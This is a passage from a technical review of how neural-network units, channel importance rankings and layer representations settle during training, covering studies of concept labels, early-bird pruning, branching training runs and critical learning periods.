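Zeiler and Fergus also published one of the earliest series of pictures from different stages of training. They trained an eight-layer network on ImageNet for 70 epochs and showed a random selection of channels from each layer at epochs 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64. Each picture came from the training image that activated the channel most at that epoch. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. They judged this from the pictures and did not measure when each layer's whole representation converged.

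Some of the pictures changed abruptly from one epoch to the next. Zeiler and Fergus attribute these jumps to a change in which image ranked first. A made-up example shows how this could happen without a jump in the weights:

| Epoch | Response to a photo of a terrier | Response to a photo of a wheel | Picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.4 | 10.0 | Terrier |
| 28 | 10.24 | 10.16 | Terrier |
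| 32 | 10.16 | 10.24 | Wheel |
| 40 | 10.0 | 10.4 | Wheel |

Both responses change steadily and by only 4% over 20 epochs, yet the top-ranked image switches from a dog to a wheel at epoch 30. Such near-ties are probably common. If a unit's responses to 1.3 million images followed a bell curve, the strongest would be about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, but on average only 0.2 standard deviations above the second strongest. A small change in the weights could then change which image ranks first.

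A jump can be only apparent, as here, but it could also be real, since a unit that changed its role would also have a new top image. Distinguishing the two cases requires the unit's responses to both the old and the new image at both checkpoints, which Zeiler and Fergus do not report. In the example above, both images activate the unit strongly throughout, whereas after a real change of role the old image would activate it only weakly. Their later pictures are also at least ten epochs apart, or about 100,000 training steps, so even a real change between two of them could have been slow.

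Using more images reduces the problem. On Park and colleagues' map, replacing one of a unit's ten top images changes only a tenth of the unit's average. Another option is to adjust an image's pixels until it activates the chosen output as strongly as possible. Punjabi and Katsaggelos did this throughout the training of a VGG16 on four classes in *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training*. By epoch 4, the image for tree frogs contained green lines and the one for flamingos contained pink shapes. The images became more complex as validation accuracy rose to 93% at epoch 23.

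These images show what activated the network's four class outputs, not its channels. One could apply the method to channels, but each image took two and a half minutes, so a layer of 256 channels would have taken almost 11 hours per checkpoint on the same hardware. The images also depend on the rules that keep them looking natural, not only on the network's weights.

### Do units begin as texture detectors?

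Bau and colleagues found no evidence that deep units detect textures or materials, such as fur, before they detect objects, such as dogs. They studied the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 steps of 256 images each, which is just over one epoch, or 3% of the 300,000-step run.

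Their published curve shows the number of concepts detected in each category. If many units had passed through a texture stage together, the texture curve would probably have risen and then fallen. A few units could still have passed through that stage at different times without visibly changing the curve.

An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), follows six units. One of them already detected snowy mountains at step 2,446, about a quarter of the way through the first epoch. Two others first detected roads, and later one detected cars and the other aeroplanes. Neither change was from a texture to an object. Roads and cars often appear in the same photographs, so the unit that came to detect cars may have gone from responding to the whole scene around a car to responding mainly to the car.

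*Concept-Monitor* reports a different sequence for a ResNet-18 trained on 365,000 photographs from Places365, a related collection. It labels units with CLIP-Dissect and compares snapshots from the ends of epochs 0 (the first), 10 and 39. In the first snapshot, the units of the last layer responded to lines, patterns and textures, and none counted as an object or scene detector. Unit 168, for example, had the label "zigzagged". Later, the units responded to more varied and complex concepts. Most of this change happened early, and the units mostly kept their roles afterward.

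The two studies found fairly similar timing. With batches of 256 images, the first two ResNet snapshots come after about 1,400 and 15,700 steps. AlexNet units began to detect objects between those points, after 10,000 steps. The studies differ on what the units did before they detected objects.

The results may differ partly because the studies treat weak matches differently. Bau and colleagues give no category to a unit whose best IoU is below 0.04, so a unit that matched a texture weakly would not appear in their curve. *Concept-Monitor* uses a similar threshold to count detectors, but places every unit on its map, however weak the match.

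The networks also differ in that AlexNet uses dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, and ResNet-18 normally does not. When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet without dropout, it ended with more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. This result makes a longer texture stage in ResNet-18 plausible, although they reported it only for trained networks.

Another possibility is that simple labels require very little learning. In another experiment, *Concept-Monitor* repeatedly removed some of the weights from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and reset the rest to their random initial values. The number of units with a recognizable concept, often a colour, rose over these repetitions. Although training affected which weights were removed, this result suggests that a simple label at epoch 0 is weak evidence that a unit has learned a role it will later give up. An untrained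 ResNet-18 would be a useful comparison for the first Places365 snapshot.

*Concept-Monitor* found the same overall pattern when it used Network Dissection for the labels, so the labelling method can't fully explain that pattern. But the method did change the apparent history of unit 373. CLIP-Dissect gave this unit a texture label at the end of training, so it seemed to have remained a texture detector. Network Dissection labelled it "amphitheatre", and on the corresponding map it moved away from the textures. Rows of curved seats form a striking texture, so both labels may describe the same responses.

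### How a map can sharpen a gradual change

The map in *Concept-Monitor* can also make units seem to change more suddenly than they do. It places each unit at a weighted average of the concepts' text vectors, where concept i has the weight

λ_i = e^(s_i/T) / Σ e^(s_j/T).

Here s_i is the unit's similarity to concept i, the sum runs over all concepts, and T is a constant that the researchers set to 0.01. Suppose there are 1,200 concepts, and the unit is equally similar to all of them except "stairs", to which it is more similar. If the difference is 0.05, "stairs" has a weight of 11%, and the unit stays near the average of all concepts. If the difference is 0.1, the weight is 95%, and the unit is almost at "stairs".

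The weight follows an S-curve as the lead grows, rising from 10% to 90% while the lead increases by only 0.044. If the lead grew at a constant rate from 0 to 0.3 over 40 epochs, the unit would cover most of the distance in about six epochs. A unit with no clear preference would also sit near the average of all concepts, so the early clustering may partly reflect weak preferences instead of a shared preference for textures. Plotting the similarities themselves would avoid both problems.

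The evidence that units keep their roles is also limited. Units 114 and 168 were in nearly the same place at epochs 10 and 39, but they could have moved away and returned between those epochs. They may also have taken up to ten epochs, a quarter of the run, to get there, which is too long to establish commitment.

### Refinement of a role

Park and colleagues' most detailed example is a unit in InceptionV3, another image classifier, trained on ImageNet. It first responded to dark backgrounds, then to circles with a dark eye-like spot, and finally to heads with a dark eye. Park and colleagues found that this change helped the network recognize goldfinches.

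The sequence could be a gradual refinement. A head with a dark eye contains a dark, round patch, so the unit may have kept responding to that patch while coming to depend on more of the area around it. Or the unit may have lost one role and acquired a similar-looking one by chance. To find out, one could show the unit images from all three stages at every checkpoint. If the role was refined, heads with dark eyes should already have activated the early unit fairly strongly, and most of the later change should be a weaker response to dark backgrounds without a head. If the role was replaced, the response to heads should have started near the average for all images.

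This test wouldn't show whether the unit settled into its role suddenly or gradually, because refinement can happen either way. Comparing epochs 1, 11 and 121, as Park and colleagues did in their main comparisons for InceptionV3, can't show this either. With only three descriptions, even a steady change over 120 epochs would look like a sequence of distinct stages.

Fine-tuning, in which a trained network continues training on new data, provides similar examples. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned to classify Places365 scenes. One unit that had detected white dogs was briefly labeled "white" and "crystalline" before becoming a waterfall detector. Although its label changed, every label fits a unit that responds to something white.

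This was typical of the layer. Of its 256 units, 139 had the same label before and after fine-tuning. Among the other 117, the old and new concepts were similar in shape for 47 units, in texture for 31, in colour for 18 and in type of object for 13. The remaining eight showed no clear similarity. When the network trained on scenes first and ImageNet second, 135 units kept their labels. A unit's earlier role seems to influence which concepts it can easily learn to detect, but these comparisons don't show whether roles change in the same way when a network starts from random weights.

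These examples are a poor basis for estimating how common such changes are. The six AlexNet units, the three ResNet-18 units and the InceptionV3 unit were all illustrations, and Park and colleagues looked specifically for changes that mattered to a class, which excludes units that hardly changed. Zeiler and Fergus chose their channels at random, but published only a picture for each. A better study would follow every unit in a layer, or a random sample, and report how many changed roles, how quickly, and whether they changed again.

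### Whether the changes matter to the network

Park and colleagues tested whether such changes affect classification by undoing them. They first estimated how important a unit's change between two epochs, t and t′, was for a class. Their measure was the share of the class's images for which moving the unit's activations from their values at t towards those at t′ would raise the class's score. In a VGG16, for example, one unit changed from responding to orange circles to responding to hands. By this measure, the change helped with 92% of bow tie images, probably because more than 70% of them show someone wearing one.

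They then divided each layer's units into four equal groups by importance. They replaced one group's activations in the network from epoch t′ with those from epoch t and measured accuracy on images of the class. They did this for 100 classes in VGG16, InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network. Undoing the most important changes reduced accuracy most, and undoing the least important ones sometimes increased it. Undoing random changes had an effect between those of the two middle groups.

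This is good evidence that the importance score identifies changes the network relies on, but weaker evidence that the units changed roles. If a unit responded to the same images at both epochs, but twice as strongly at t′, replacing its new activations with the old ones could still reduce accuracy because later layers had adapted to the stronger response. One could check this by rescaling the old activations to match the mean and spread of the new ones before inserting them.

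### Diversity rises early, but units keep moving

Park and colleagues also measured how diverse the roles in a network are. They used the differential entropy of the units' positions on a two-dimensional version of the map, averaged over its two dimensions. Entropy is higher when the units are more spread out. In a well-trained VGG16 it developed as follows:

| Epoch | Diversity | Share of the total rise |
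|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0% |
| 5 | 1.90 | 81% |
| 21 | 2.06 | 97% |
| 207 | 2.09 | 100% |

More than four-fifths of the rise in diversity came in the first five epochs, which are 2.4% of the run. This supports the early spread of roles reported in *Concept-Monitor*. But diversity describes the whole network and doesn't change if two units swap roles, so a stable value doesn't mean that individual units have settled into fixed roles.

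The units continued to move after epoch 21, even though diversity hardly changed. Their average displacement on the full map was 2.08 × 10⁻⁴ between epochs 5 and 21, and 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ between epochs 21 and 207. Since the second interval is almost 12 times as long, its average displacement per epoch was about eight times smaller, which is consistent with slow drift after an early period of rapid change. Some of the movement may come from changes in the ranking of nearly tied images. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints late in training would show how much of it does.

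### Losing roles at high learning rates

A learning rate that is too high can destroy the roles that units have acquired. Park and colleagues trained another VGG16 at five times the recommended rate. Its diversity was 1.89 at epoch 3 and 1.48 at epoch 12, then fell to −1.80 at epoch 13 and was still there at epoch 14. (Differential entropy can be negative.) Almost all the units in the last convolutional layer then responded mainly to image backgrounds, and 40 more epochs of training did not restore their roles.

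This is the clearest abrupt change in any of these studies. A fall this large in one epoch requires many units to move, and it shows that sudden changes can appear in the map. But the units may have stopped responding to differences between images, in which case their top images would be nearly meaningless. A plot of how much each unit's activation varied across images would show whether the units still had roles.

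The outcome was less severe in an InceptionV3 with too high a learning rate, which fell from 1.82 at epoch 4 to 1.32 at epoch 70 but recovered to 1.80 by epoch 100. Park and colleagues do not report whether individual units regained their old roles or took new ones. In *Concept-Monitor*, a ResNet-18 with a constantly high learning rate never developed much diversity and reached only 3% accuracy.

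### Concepts as directions

Like Fel and colleagues, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, study directions in a layer's activations instead of single channels. If a is the list of activations that an image produces, the direction for a concept is

v = (mean of a over images of the concept) − (mean of a over those images and a random set).

An image counts as showing the concept if its activations lie further along v than the overall mean. The accuracy of this rule measures how well the layer separates the concept from random images. The method is fast enough to repeat at every epoch. Schmalwasser and colleagues did so for textures such as "striped" and "polka-dotted" at the end of each of the four blocks of a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet.

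Average accuracy for the textures rose during training and was generally higher in the early and middle blocks than in the last. It rose sharply each time the researchers cut the learning rate tenfold, as did the network's test accuracy. Because many concepts improved at once, and at times set by the researchers, these jumps are poor evidence that particular units settled on a concept at their own separate times. More likely, the smaller steps made the weights fluctuate less, which made existing features more reliable.

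Zeiler and Fergus also lowered the learning rate whenever the validation error stopped falling, so some of the late development in their upper layers could be due to those reductions. Any study of single channels should mark the epochs when the learning rate changed and check whether units seem to settle into a role mainly at those times.

Some textures became less prominent with depth. When Schmalwasser and colleagues ranked them by accuracy over all of training, "wave" came first in the first block but 32nd in the last, while "lined" remained near the top throughout. Because the researchers calculated a new direction at every epoch, these rankings do not show how any one channel changed. Accuracy could stay the same while the concept moved from one group of channels to another.

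### Features that move between layers

Features can also move from one layer to another. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, studied this in a small 12-layer vision transformer trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs. At many combinations of layer and epoch, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a longer list. It turned 192 numbers per image into a list of up to 960 features. They followed these features rather than convolutional channels or the transformer's own units.

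To find a feature elsewhere in the network, Järve and colleagues looked for one that ranked the test images in a similar order. They counted a feature as migrating if the centre of the layers where it was detectable shifted by more than one layer and it wasn't spread widely across the network. Features migrated most often early in training, and mainly towards earlier layers. The average shift reached about 2.5 layers for features from the early layers and early epochs. At most about 4% of the features from any one layer and epoch migrated towards deeper layers.

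In Järve and colleagues' transformers, deeper layers stabilized first and more completely, whereas Zeiler and Fergus found that the lower layers of their convolutional network settled first. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies define stability differently. Järve and colleagues call a feature stable if it stays near one layer, even if the weights that produce it keep changing, while Zeiler and Fergus considered a channel settled when its picture stopped changing. The architectures also differ, and the transformer results come from a single training run on each of two datasets.

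The features also became more class-specific. In a sample from several layers, 8% of the active features at epoch 1 responded mainly to one class, compared with 27% at epoch 100 and 33% at epoch 300. Järve and colleagues found no clear relation between a feature's type and its migration.

The feature a convolutional channel represents might move to another layer, even though the channel itself can't. If features migrate in convolutional networks as well, a channel in layer 8 could stop responding to wheels while one in layer 6 started to. Someone following only the layer 8 channel would conclude that it had not settled into a stable role, although the network had detected wheels throughout.

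## When the ranking of channels settles

A channel's importance (how much worse the network performs without it) is different from its role (what it responds to). A channel could become indispensable in epoch 3, when it responds to fur, and still be indispensable in epoch 60, when it responds to dogs' faces. Another could detect wheels throughout training but lose its importance once three other channels also detect wheels. A ranking of channels by importance could therefore settle long before their roles do, or long after. Rankings also take much less computation than concept labels, so researchers can easily produce a new one at every epoch.

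### Early-bird tickets

Much of the evidence comes from attempts to reduce the computation needed for training by pruning, or removing the parts of a network that matter least. According to Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains a much smaller one, a "winning ticket", that could learn the task equally well on its own. Finding it normally requires training the large network to the end. In 2020, Haoran You's team reported finding good smaller networks, which they called early-bird tickets, after a fraction of the usual training.

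Their method ranks channels by a number from batch normalization, which computes

output = γ · (input − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

for each channel. The mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images, and training adjusts γ and β. Since the division gives every channel a standard deviation of 1, the scale γ determines how much the channel's output varies. A channel with γ near zero has almost the same output for every image, so the network can usually do without it.

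At the end of each epoch, the program does the following:

1. It ranks the channels by γ.
2. It writes a mask with a 1 for each channel it would keep and a 0 for each channel it would prune. All channels stay in the network for now.
3. It computes the Hamming distance between this mask and each of the last few masks, which is the share of positions where they differ.
4. If the largest of these distances is below a threshold, it removes the channels marked 0 and trains the rest to the end.

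*Exploring Lottery Ticket Hypothesis in Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) applies the rule to networks that communicate in pulses, using the last five masks and a threshold of 0.02. *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) extends the approach to diffusion models, which generate images.

Here is a made-up example with eight channels, of which the program would keep four:

| Epoch | Channels by scale, largest first | Mask for channels 1 to 8 | Distance from previous mask |
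|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 2, 5, 4, 7, 1, 6, 3 | 01011001 | – |
| 2 | 1, 7, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5, 3 | 11010010 | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 7, 4, 6, 2, 5, 8, 3 | 10010110 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 4, 1, 7, 6, 2, 5, 8, 3 | 10010110 | 0 |

Between epochs 2 and 3, channel 6 replaces channel 2, which changes two positions in the mask. Between epochs 3 and 4, the mask stays the same, although channel 4 moves from third place to first in the ranking.

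In real networks, the distance levelled off after roughly 10% of training, according to Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues (2020), in *OrthoReg*. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 with three networks, one of them MobileNet-V1, a small network for phones. They pruned ResNet-34 after 15 of 160 epochs and the other two after 25. These are the final test accuracies:

| Channels pruned | ResNet-34 | VGG-13 | MobileNet-V1 |
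|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| 25% | 74.0% | 66.7% | 67.5% |
| 50% | 73.4% | 66.0% | 68.2% |
| 75% | 71.5% | 65.7% | 65.6% |

Removing half the channels lowered performance by at most one percentage point. The learning rate stayed at 0.1 until the pruning, so smaller steps can't explain why a ranking would settle this early. But the mask doesn't settle this early on every task. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) describes work on object recognition in which the mask stabilized only after the middle stage of training.

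A small distance can also be misleading. Two unrelated masks that each prune a share p of the channels differ, on average, in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of positions. That is 0.5 if they prune half the channels but 0.18 if they prune a tenth, so a distance of 0.1 means much closer agreement in the first case than in the second.

The test can also miss slow drift. Suppose the mask changes by just under 0.02 every five epochs, and no channel ever returns to its earlier status. The rule would stop at epoch 15, but over the remaining 145 epochs the changes would add up to almost 0.58, more than the distance between two unrelated masks. This case is extreme, but it's a good reason to compare early masks with the final one as well as with their neighbours.

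### Would other channels have done as well?

The accuracy of an early-bird ticket doesn't prove that its channels were the right ones to keep. In *When to Prune?*, Shen, Molchanov and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They pruned half the channels at epoch 10 of 90 and trained the rest to the end, reaching 73.98% accuracy. They then repeated this from epoch 10 with ten other selections of channels, keeping the same number in each layer. The final accuracy differed by only 0.36 percentage points on average.

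Shen and colleagues conclude that the number of channels in each layer matters more than which channels they are. Their own test for when to prune therefore ignores the channels' identities. If a layer would keep n₁ channels at one epoch and n₂ at another, its distance is

|n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂).

A layer that keeps channels 1 to 4 at one epoch and 5 to 8 at the next has a distance of zero by this measure, but the maximum Hamming distance of 1. Averaged over layers, the counts changed rapidly in the first few epochs and slowly afterwards. The number of channels kept in each layer can therefore settle while individual channels are still moving in and out of the selection.

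The small difference in accuracy has two plausible explanations. Many channels may have served the same function at epoch 10, so that almost any selection included at least one of each kind. Or the remaining channels may have adapted to replace the missing functions during the next 80 epochs. Measuring accuracy after pruning but before any retraining would help distinguish these explanations. If the channels adapted, the choice of which to keep should affect accuracy much more before retraining than at the end.

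Redundancy also makes it harder to define importance for a single channel. Lubana and colleagues estimate the effect of removing a filter w on the loss L from the inner product w·∇L, where ∇L is the gradient for that filter's weights. The filter's importance score is the square of this product. Suppose two filters have inner products of 0.5 and −0.5. Each scores 0.25, but the estimated effects of removing them cancel, so the pair scores zero. If both inner products were 0.5, the pair would score 1, twice the sum of the separate scores. In an ordinary VGG-13, the sum of the separate scores had almost no correlation with the actual damage from removing large groups of filters.

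A channel can also rise in a ranking by the scale γ without becoming more important. If the channel is followed by a ReLU, doubling its γ and β and halving the weights that the next layer applies to it leaves the network's function unchanged.

### Changes near the top of the ranking

Paganini and Forde (2020), in *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, studied the ranking of individual weights instead of whole channels. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, to recognize handwritten digits, and compared the masks from pruning after one epoch and after 30. The order of the weights had not settled after one epoch. Most swaps in rank happened within the first few epochs, when some weights moved from the smallest quarter to the largest or the reverse. But they warn that the smaller, later movements might still matter a great deal for a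 reliable ranking.

Paganini and Forde's results cast doubt on weight size as a measure of a channel's importance. They repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining input channels from each layer and retrained the network from its initial weights. After ten rounds, accuracy was 82.0% when they removed the channels with the smallest weights and 79.2% when they chose channels at random. They suggest that the channels are either highly redundant or differ in importance in ways that the size of their weights doesn't reflect. In either case, knowing when the size ranking settles would reveal little about when the network comes to depend on particular channels.

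A mask ignores any change in order that doesn't cross the line between kept and pruned channels. Wang, Dun and colleagues (2022), in *Loft*, use a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking. They rank a layer's filters by the size of their weights at two epochs, and define the filter distance as

F = Σ (1/i) · |ln i − ln σ(i)|,

where i is a filter's rank at the first epoch, σ(i) is its rank at the second, and the sum runs over all filters. Exchanging the filters in first and second place contributes (1 + 1/2) · ln 2 ≈ 1.04. Exchanging those in seventh and eighth place contributes only about 0.04.

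The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a ranking is settling. In the eight-channel example, the mask distance falls from 0.25 between epochs 2 and 3 to zero between epochs 3 and 4. The filter distance for the same rankings rises from 0.40 to 1.26, because the top three channels change places.

Wang, Dun and colleagues computed the filter distance between all pairs of epochs for a WideResNet18, a ResNet-18 with more channels, as it trained on ImageNet. The ranking changed rapidly for about 15 epochs, was fairly settled between epochs 15 and 60, and was fully stable from around epoch 60. Comparing all pairs of epochs is more convincing than comparing only neighbouring ones, because it rules out slow drift within the stable period. However, common ImageNet schedules cut the learning rate at epoch 60, which could explain some of the stability.

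*Feature Lottery?* (2026) also found a partial early ranking, in the features of a sparse autoencoder during the autoencoder's own training. It scored each feature by how consistently it responds to one part of speech. The correlation between features' scores and their final scores was 0.41 after 5% of training and rose to 0.88 by the end. One could therefore identify many of the best features early, but their exact order was far from settled. If CNN channels behave similarly, an early ranking could be good enough for pruning even if it doesn't reliably predict each channel's final state.

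### What the weights contain after a few hundred steps

Rankings by size leave out the pattern of weights inside each filter, which determines what the filter responds to. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos tested how much that pattern matters early in training. They fully trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, removed the smallest 20% of its weights, reset the rest to their values at an early step k, and repeated the process. Very sparse networks are hard to train from a poor starting point, so their final accuracy measures how useful the weights at step k were.

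Networks with 16.8% of their weights left could match the full network when restarted from step 500. Restarting from later than step 2,000 brought almost no further improvement, even though the original network's accuracy at that step was still more than ten percentage points below its final level. The weights were therefore a useful starting point well before they reached their final values. They continued to grow, change sign and move away from initialization, but more and more slowly after about step 500.

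The researchers then altered the weights at step k before training the sparse networks. The table shows how much of the benefit of early training remained. The noise is in units of σ, the standard deviation of each layer's initial weights.

| Change to the weights at step k | k = 500 | k = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep their sizes, restore the initial signs | Part of it | Part of it |
| Keep their signs, restore the initial sizes | None | Part of it |
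| Shuffle the weights within each layer | None | None |
| Shuffle the weights within each filter | Little | Little |
| Add noise of 0.5σ | Part of it | Most of it |
| Add noise of 2σ | None | Part of it |

Shuffling the weights within a filter destroyed most of the benefit, even though it doesn't change their overall size and so leaves any ranking of filters by size unchanged. By step 500, the network already depended on how the weights were arranged, which neither a pruning mask nor the filter distance records. Some of the damage may have come simply from how much the weights changed. Across all the alterations, the size of the change had a correlation with final accuracy of −0.67 for those made at step 500 and −0.73 for those made at step 2,000, so it accounted for about half of the variation.

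The greater tolerance for noise at step 2,000 suggests that the important patterns had become stronger by then, but it doesn't show that they were final. Over the next hundred epochs, training could still replace a filter's pattern that was clear enough to survive added noise.

Frankle and colleagues also tested whether the network needs the correct class labels to reach a useful state. Pretraining on random labels for up to ten epochs was no better than starting from the initial weights. Pretraining the network to predict how far each picture had been rotated, which requires no class labels, did produce a state as useful as the one at step 500, but it took 40 epochs instead of 1.25. Pretraining on blurred pictures with the correct labels also worked after 40 epochs.

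The rotation result shows that a network can reach the useful state without class labels, so that state probably does not consist mainly of channels with specific class roles. It more likely consists of general features, such as edges and shapes. The failure with random labels is harder to explain, because Chowers and Weiss found that a first layer trained on random labels developed nearly the usual energy profile. The useful state therefore probably involves more than the first layer's overall response to each spatial frequency.

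### Branching a training run

A more direct way to find out what early training fixes is to make two copies of a partly trained network and continue them separately. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for k steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with the images in different random orders and with different random alterations, such as crops. They then computed the error of networks on the straight line between the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂:

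W(a) = a·W₁ + (1 − a)·W₂, for a between 0 and 1.

They measured instability as the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two copies. For example, if the copies have errors of 8% and 9% and the highest error on the line is 30%, the instability is 21.5 percentage points. They called a network stable if its instability was below two percentage points.

When the copies separated at initialization, networks on the line between them did no better than random guessing, except in the case of a small network for handwritten digits. Later separation reduced the instability, until the copies had no barrier between them:

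| Network | Training images | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures use errors on test images. With training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the branching points tested. On CIFAR-10, the results were the same when both copies trained for the full number of steps after separating, so the effect there can't be explained by late copies spending less time apart.

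The absence of a barrier is indirect evidence about individual channels. Suppose channel 1 detects wheels and channel 2 detects fur in one copy, and the roles are swapped in the other. Halfway between the copies, both channels would mix the two filters, and the next layer would receive neither signal clearly. If many channels had swapped roles, we would expect high error at that midpoint. Low error therefore suggests that most channels the network relies on have compatible roles in the two copies. A direct test would correlate each channel's responses in one copy with the same channel's responses in the other, but Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues compared only weights, errors and predictions.

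Even if the roles do match, the channels may not have had them when the copies separated. A channel could respond to textures in both copies at epoch 18 and to wheels in both by epoch 50, because the network's state at epoch 18 makes that change likely regardless of the order of the images. In ResNet-50, stability also comes long after the peak in class selectivity that Ranadive and colleagues found in the first epoch. The outcome can therefore become predictable after one change in a channel but before another.

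Other comparisons between the copies show no special change when the networks become stable. The distance between their weights fell steadily as the branching point moved later, and was still far from zero at that point. In unpruned networks, the number of test images on which the two copies disagreed hardly depended on the branching point. In pruned versions of ResNet-20, however, that number fell from about 1,100 out of 10,000 to 350 once the networks were stable.

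### Whether lower layers settle first

Layers may settle at different times, and a single date for the whole network would hide this. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared each layer during training with its final state. They represented a unit by the list of its responses to a set of images, and a layer by the space of all weighted sums of these lists. Their method first keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each version of the layer. It then finds the pair of directions, one from each version, that correlate most strongly, then the next best pair, and so on. The similarity between the two versions is the average of these correlations.

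In a plain convolutional network and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, layers closer to the input generally reached their final state earlier, except for the very top layers. Raghu and colleagues used this to save computation by freezing layers one by one from the bottom. In a ten-layer network, for instance, the third layer would stop training after 30% of the run. Freezing also improved accuracy on new images, so the lower layers can't have needed much of their later training. The improvement is weaker evidence that these layers had finished learning, because Chowers and Weiss got almost normal accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a first layer frozen at random weights.

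*Which Layer is Learning Faster?* supports the bottom-up order and attributes it to flatter loss minima in the lower layers, which make their gradients steadier. But *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) points out that published explanations partly conflict. Lower layers may stop changing because they have reached good weights, or because their gradients have become too small to move them further. One could distinguish these two causes by restarting a lower layer's training with a larger step size and checking whether the loss falls.

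The bottom-up order also describes whole layers. Like the energy profile, the similarity stays the same if channels exchange roles or mix with each other, so a layer can reach a similarity of 1 while its individual units are still changing. The directions that matter in a layer often involve several units. In a fully connected layer of 512 units, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer, and Raghu and colleagues estimated that each of the leading 20 was spread over at least five units on average.

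In recent studies of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, the point at which representations settle depends heavily on the measure. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026), similarity based on CKA and on which inputs are nearest neighbours levelled off after about 4% of training, while measures of the representation's overall shape levelled off at about 25%. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) compares dictionaries of representative activations, computed separately for each layer and checkpoint. By this measure, only the first two layers converged, and not until the last third of training.

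## Critical periods: what early defects leave behind

Comparing a layer with its final state shows when it stops changing in an ordinary training run, but not whether it could still change. To test that, researchers interfere with early training, remove the interference and check whether the network recovers. Biologists first used this method on animals, and found that covering one of a kitten's eyes early in its development permanently impairs vision in that eye, while covering it later does much less harm. They call the sensitive stretch a critical period. A network likewise has a critical period if a temporary defect in its early training data permanently lowers its accuracy. Suppressing class selectivity early in training did not have this lasting effect.

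### Blurred images first, clean images later

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained All-CNN, a plain stack of nine convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. For the first t epochs, they shrank every image from 32×32 to 8×8 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. They then trained for 160 more epochs on the original images and plotted final accuracy against t. If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate than one trained only on the original images, with up to about three times the error.

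This plot can't separate the effect of the blur's length from the effect of its timing, because a longer blur also ends later. Achille and colleagues therefore also blurred the images for a 40-epoch window that started at different points in training. The damage was greatest when the window started around epoch 30, in the middle of the period when accuracy normally rises fastest. Windows that started much later did little or no harm.

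The learning rate complicates both experiments. It started at 0.05 and fell by 3% every epoch, so a network whose blur ended at epoch 60 began its clean training at 16% of the original rate. Every network was trained on the same number of clean images, but those with a longer blur received smaller weight updates during that training. To test whether this caused the damage, Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a constant rate of 0.001. They found a similar critical period on a longer time scale, so a falling rate can't be the only cause. But 0.001 is a fiftieth of the usual starting rate, and the control doesn't show what happens if the rate is high when the blur ends.

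Other networks also had critical periods. ResNet-18's was even sharper than All-CNN's, and a fully connected network had one when trained on handwritten digits. Replacing ordinary gradient descent with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, made little difference. Adding convolutional layers made the damage worse. Stronger weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero at every step, made the critical period longer and less sharp. Achille and colleagues suggest that weight decay slows training and limits how far the higher layers can compensate for the blur, which pushes the lower layers to keep learning.

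### Which defects leave a mark

Achille and colleagues found that some drastic changes to the data did almost no lasting harm. They turned all the images upside down, or permuted the class labels so that every cat counted as a truck, for example, and the network soon recovered in both cases once they restored the data. An upside-down photograph has edges and textures much like those of an upright one, so most early filters remain useful. Permuted labels require changes mainly in the last layer.

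Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested many other defects on a ResNet-18, also using CIFAR-10. The table combines both sets of results. Pawlak's are for moderately strong defects and a falling learning rate.

| Early defect | Study | Lasting loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong blur | Achille and colleagues | Large |
| Random noise instead of images | Achille and colleagues | Smaller than for blur |
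| Upside-down images, permuted labels | Achille and colleagues | Almost none |
| Changed brightness or colour saturation | Pawlak | None |
| Moderate blur, fog, snow | Pawlak | Under 2 percentage points |
| Pixelation, added noise, JPEG compression | Pawlak | Over 2 percentage points |

A network trained first on random noise had learned nothing about natural images when the clean ones arrived, and it had to learn everything at a reduced learning rate. Yet it ended up more accurate than a network trained first on blurred images. If late learning at a low rate were the whole problem, noise should have done at least as much harm as blur. Something the network learns from blurred images must interfere with later learning.

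### The first layer after early blur

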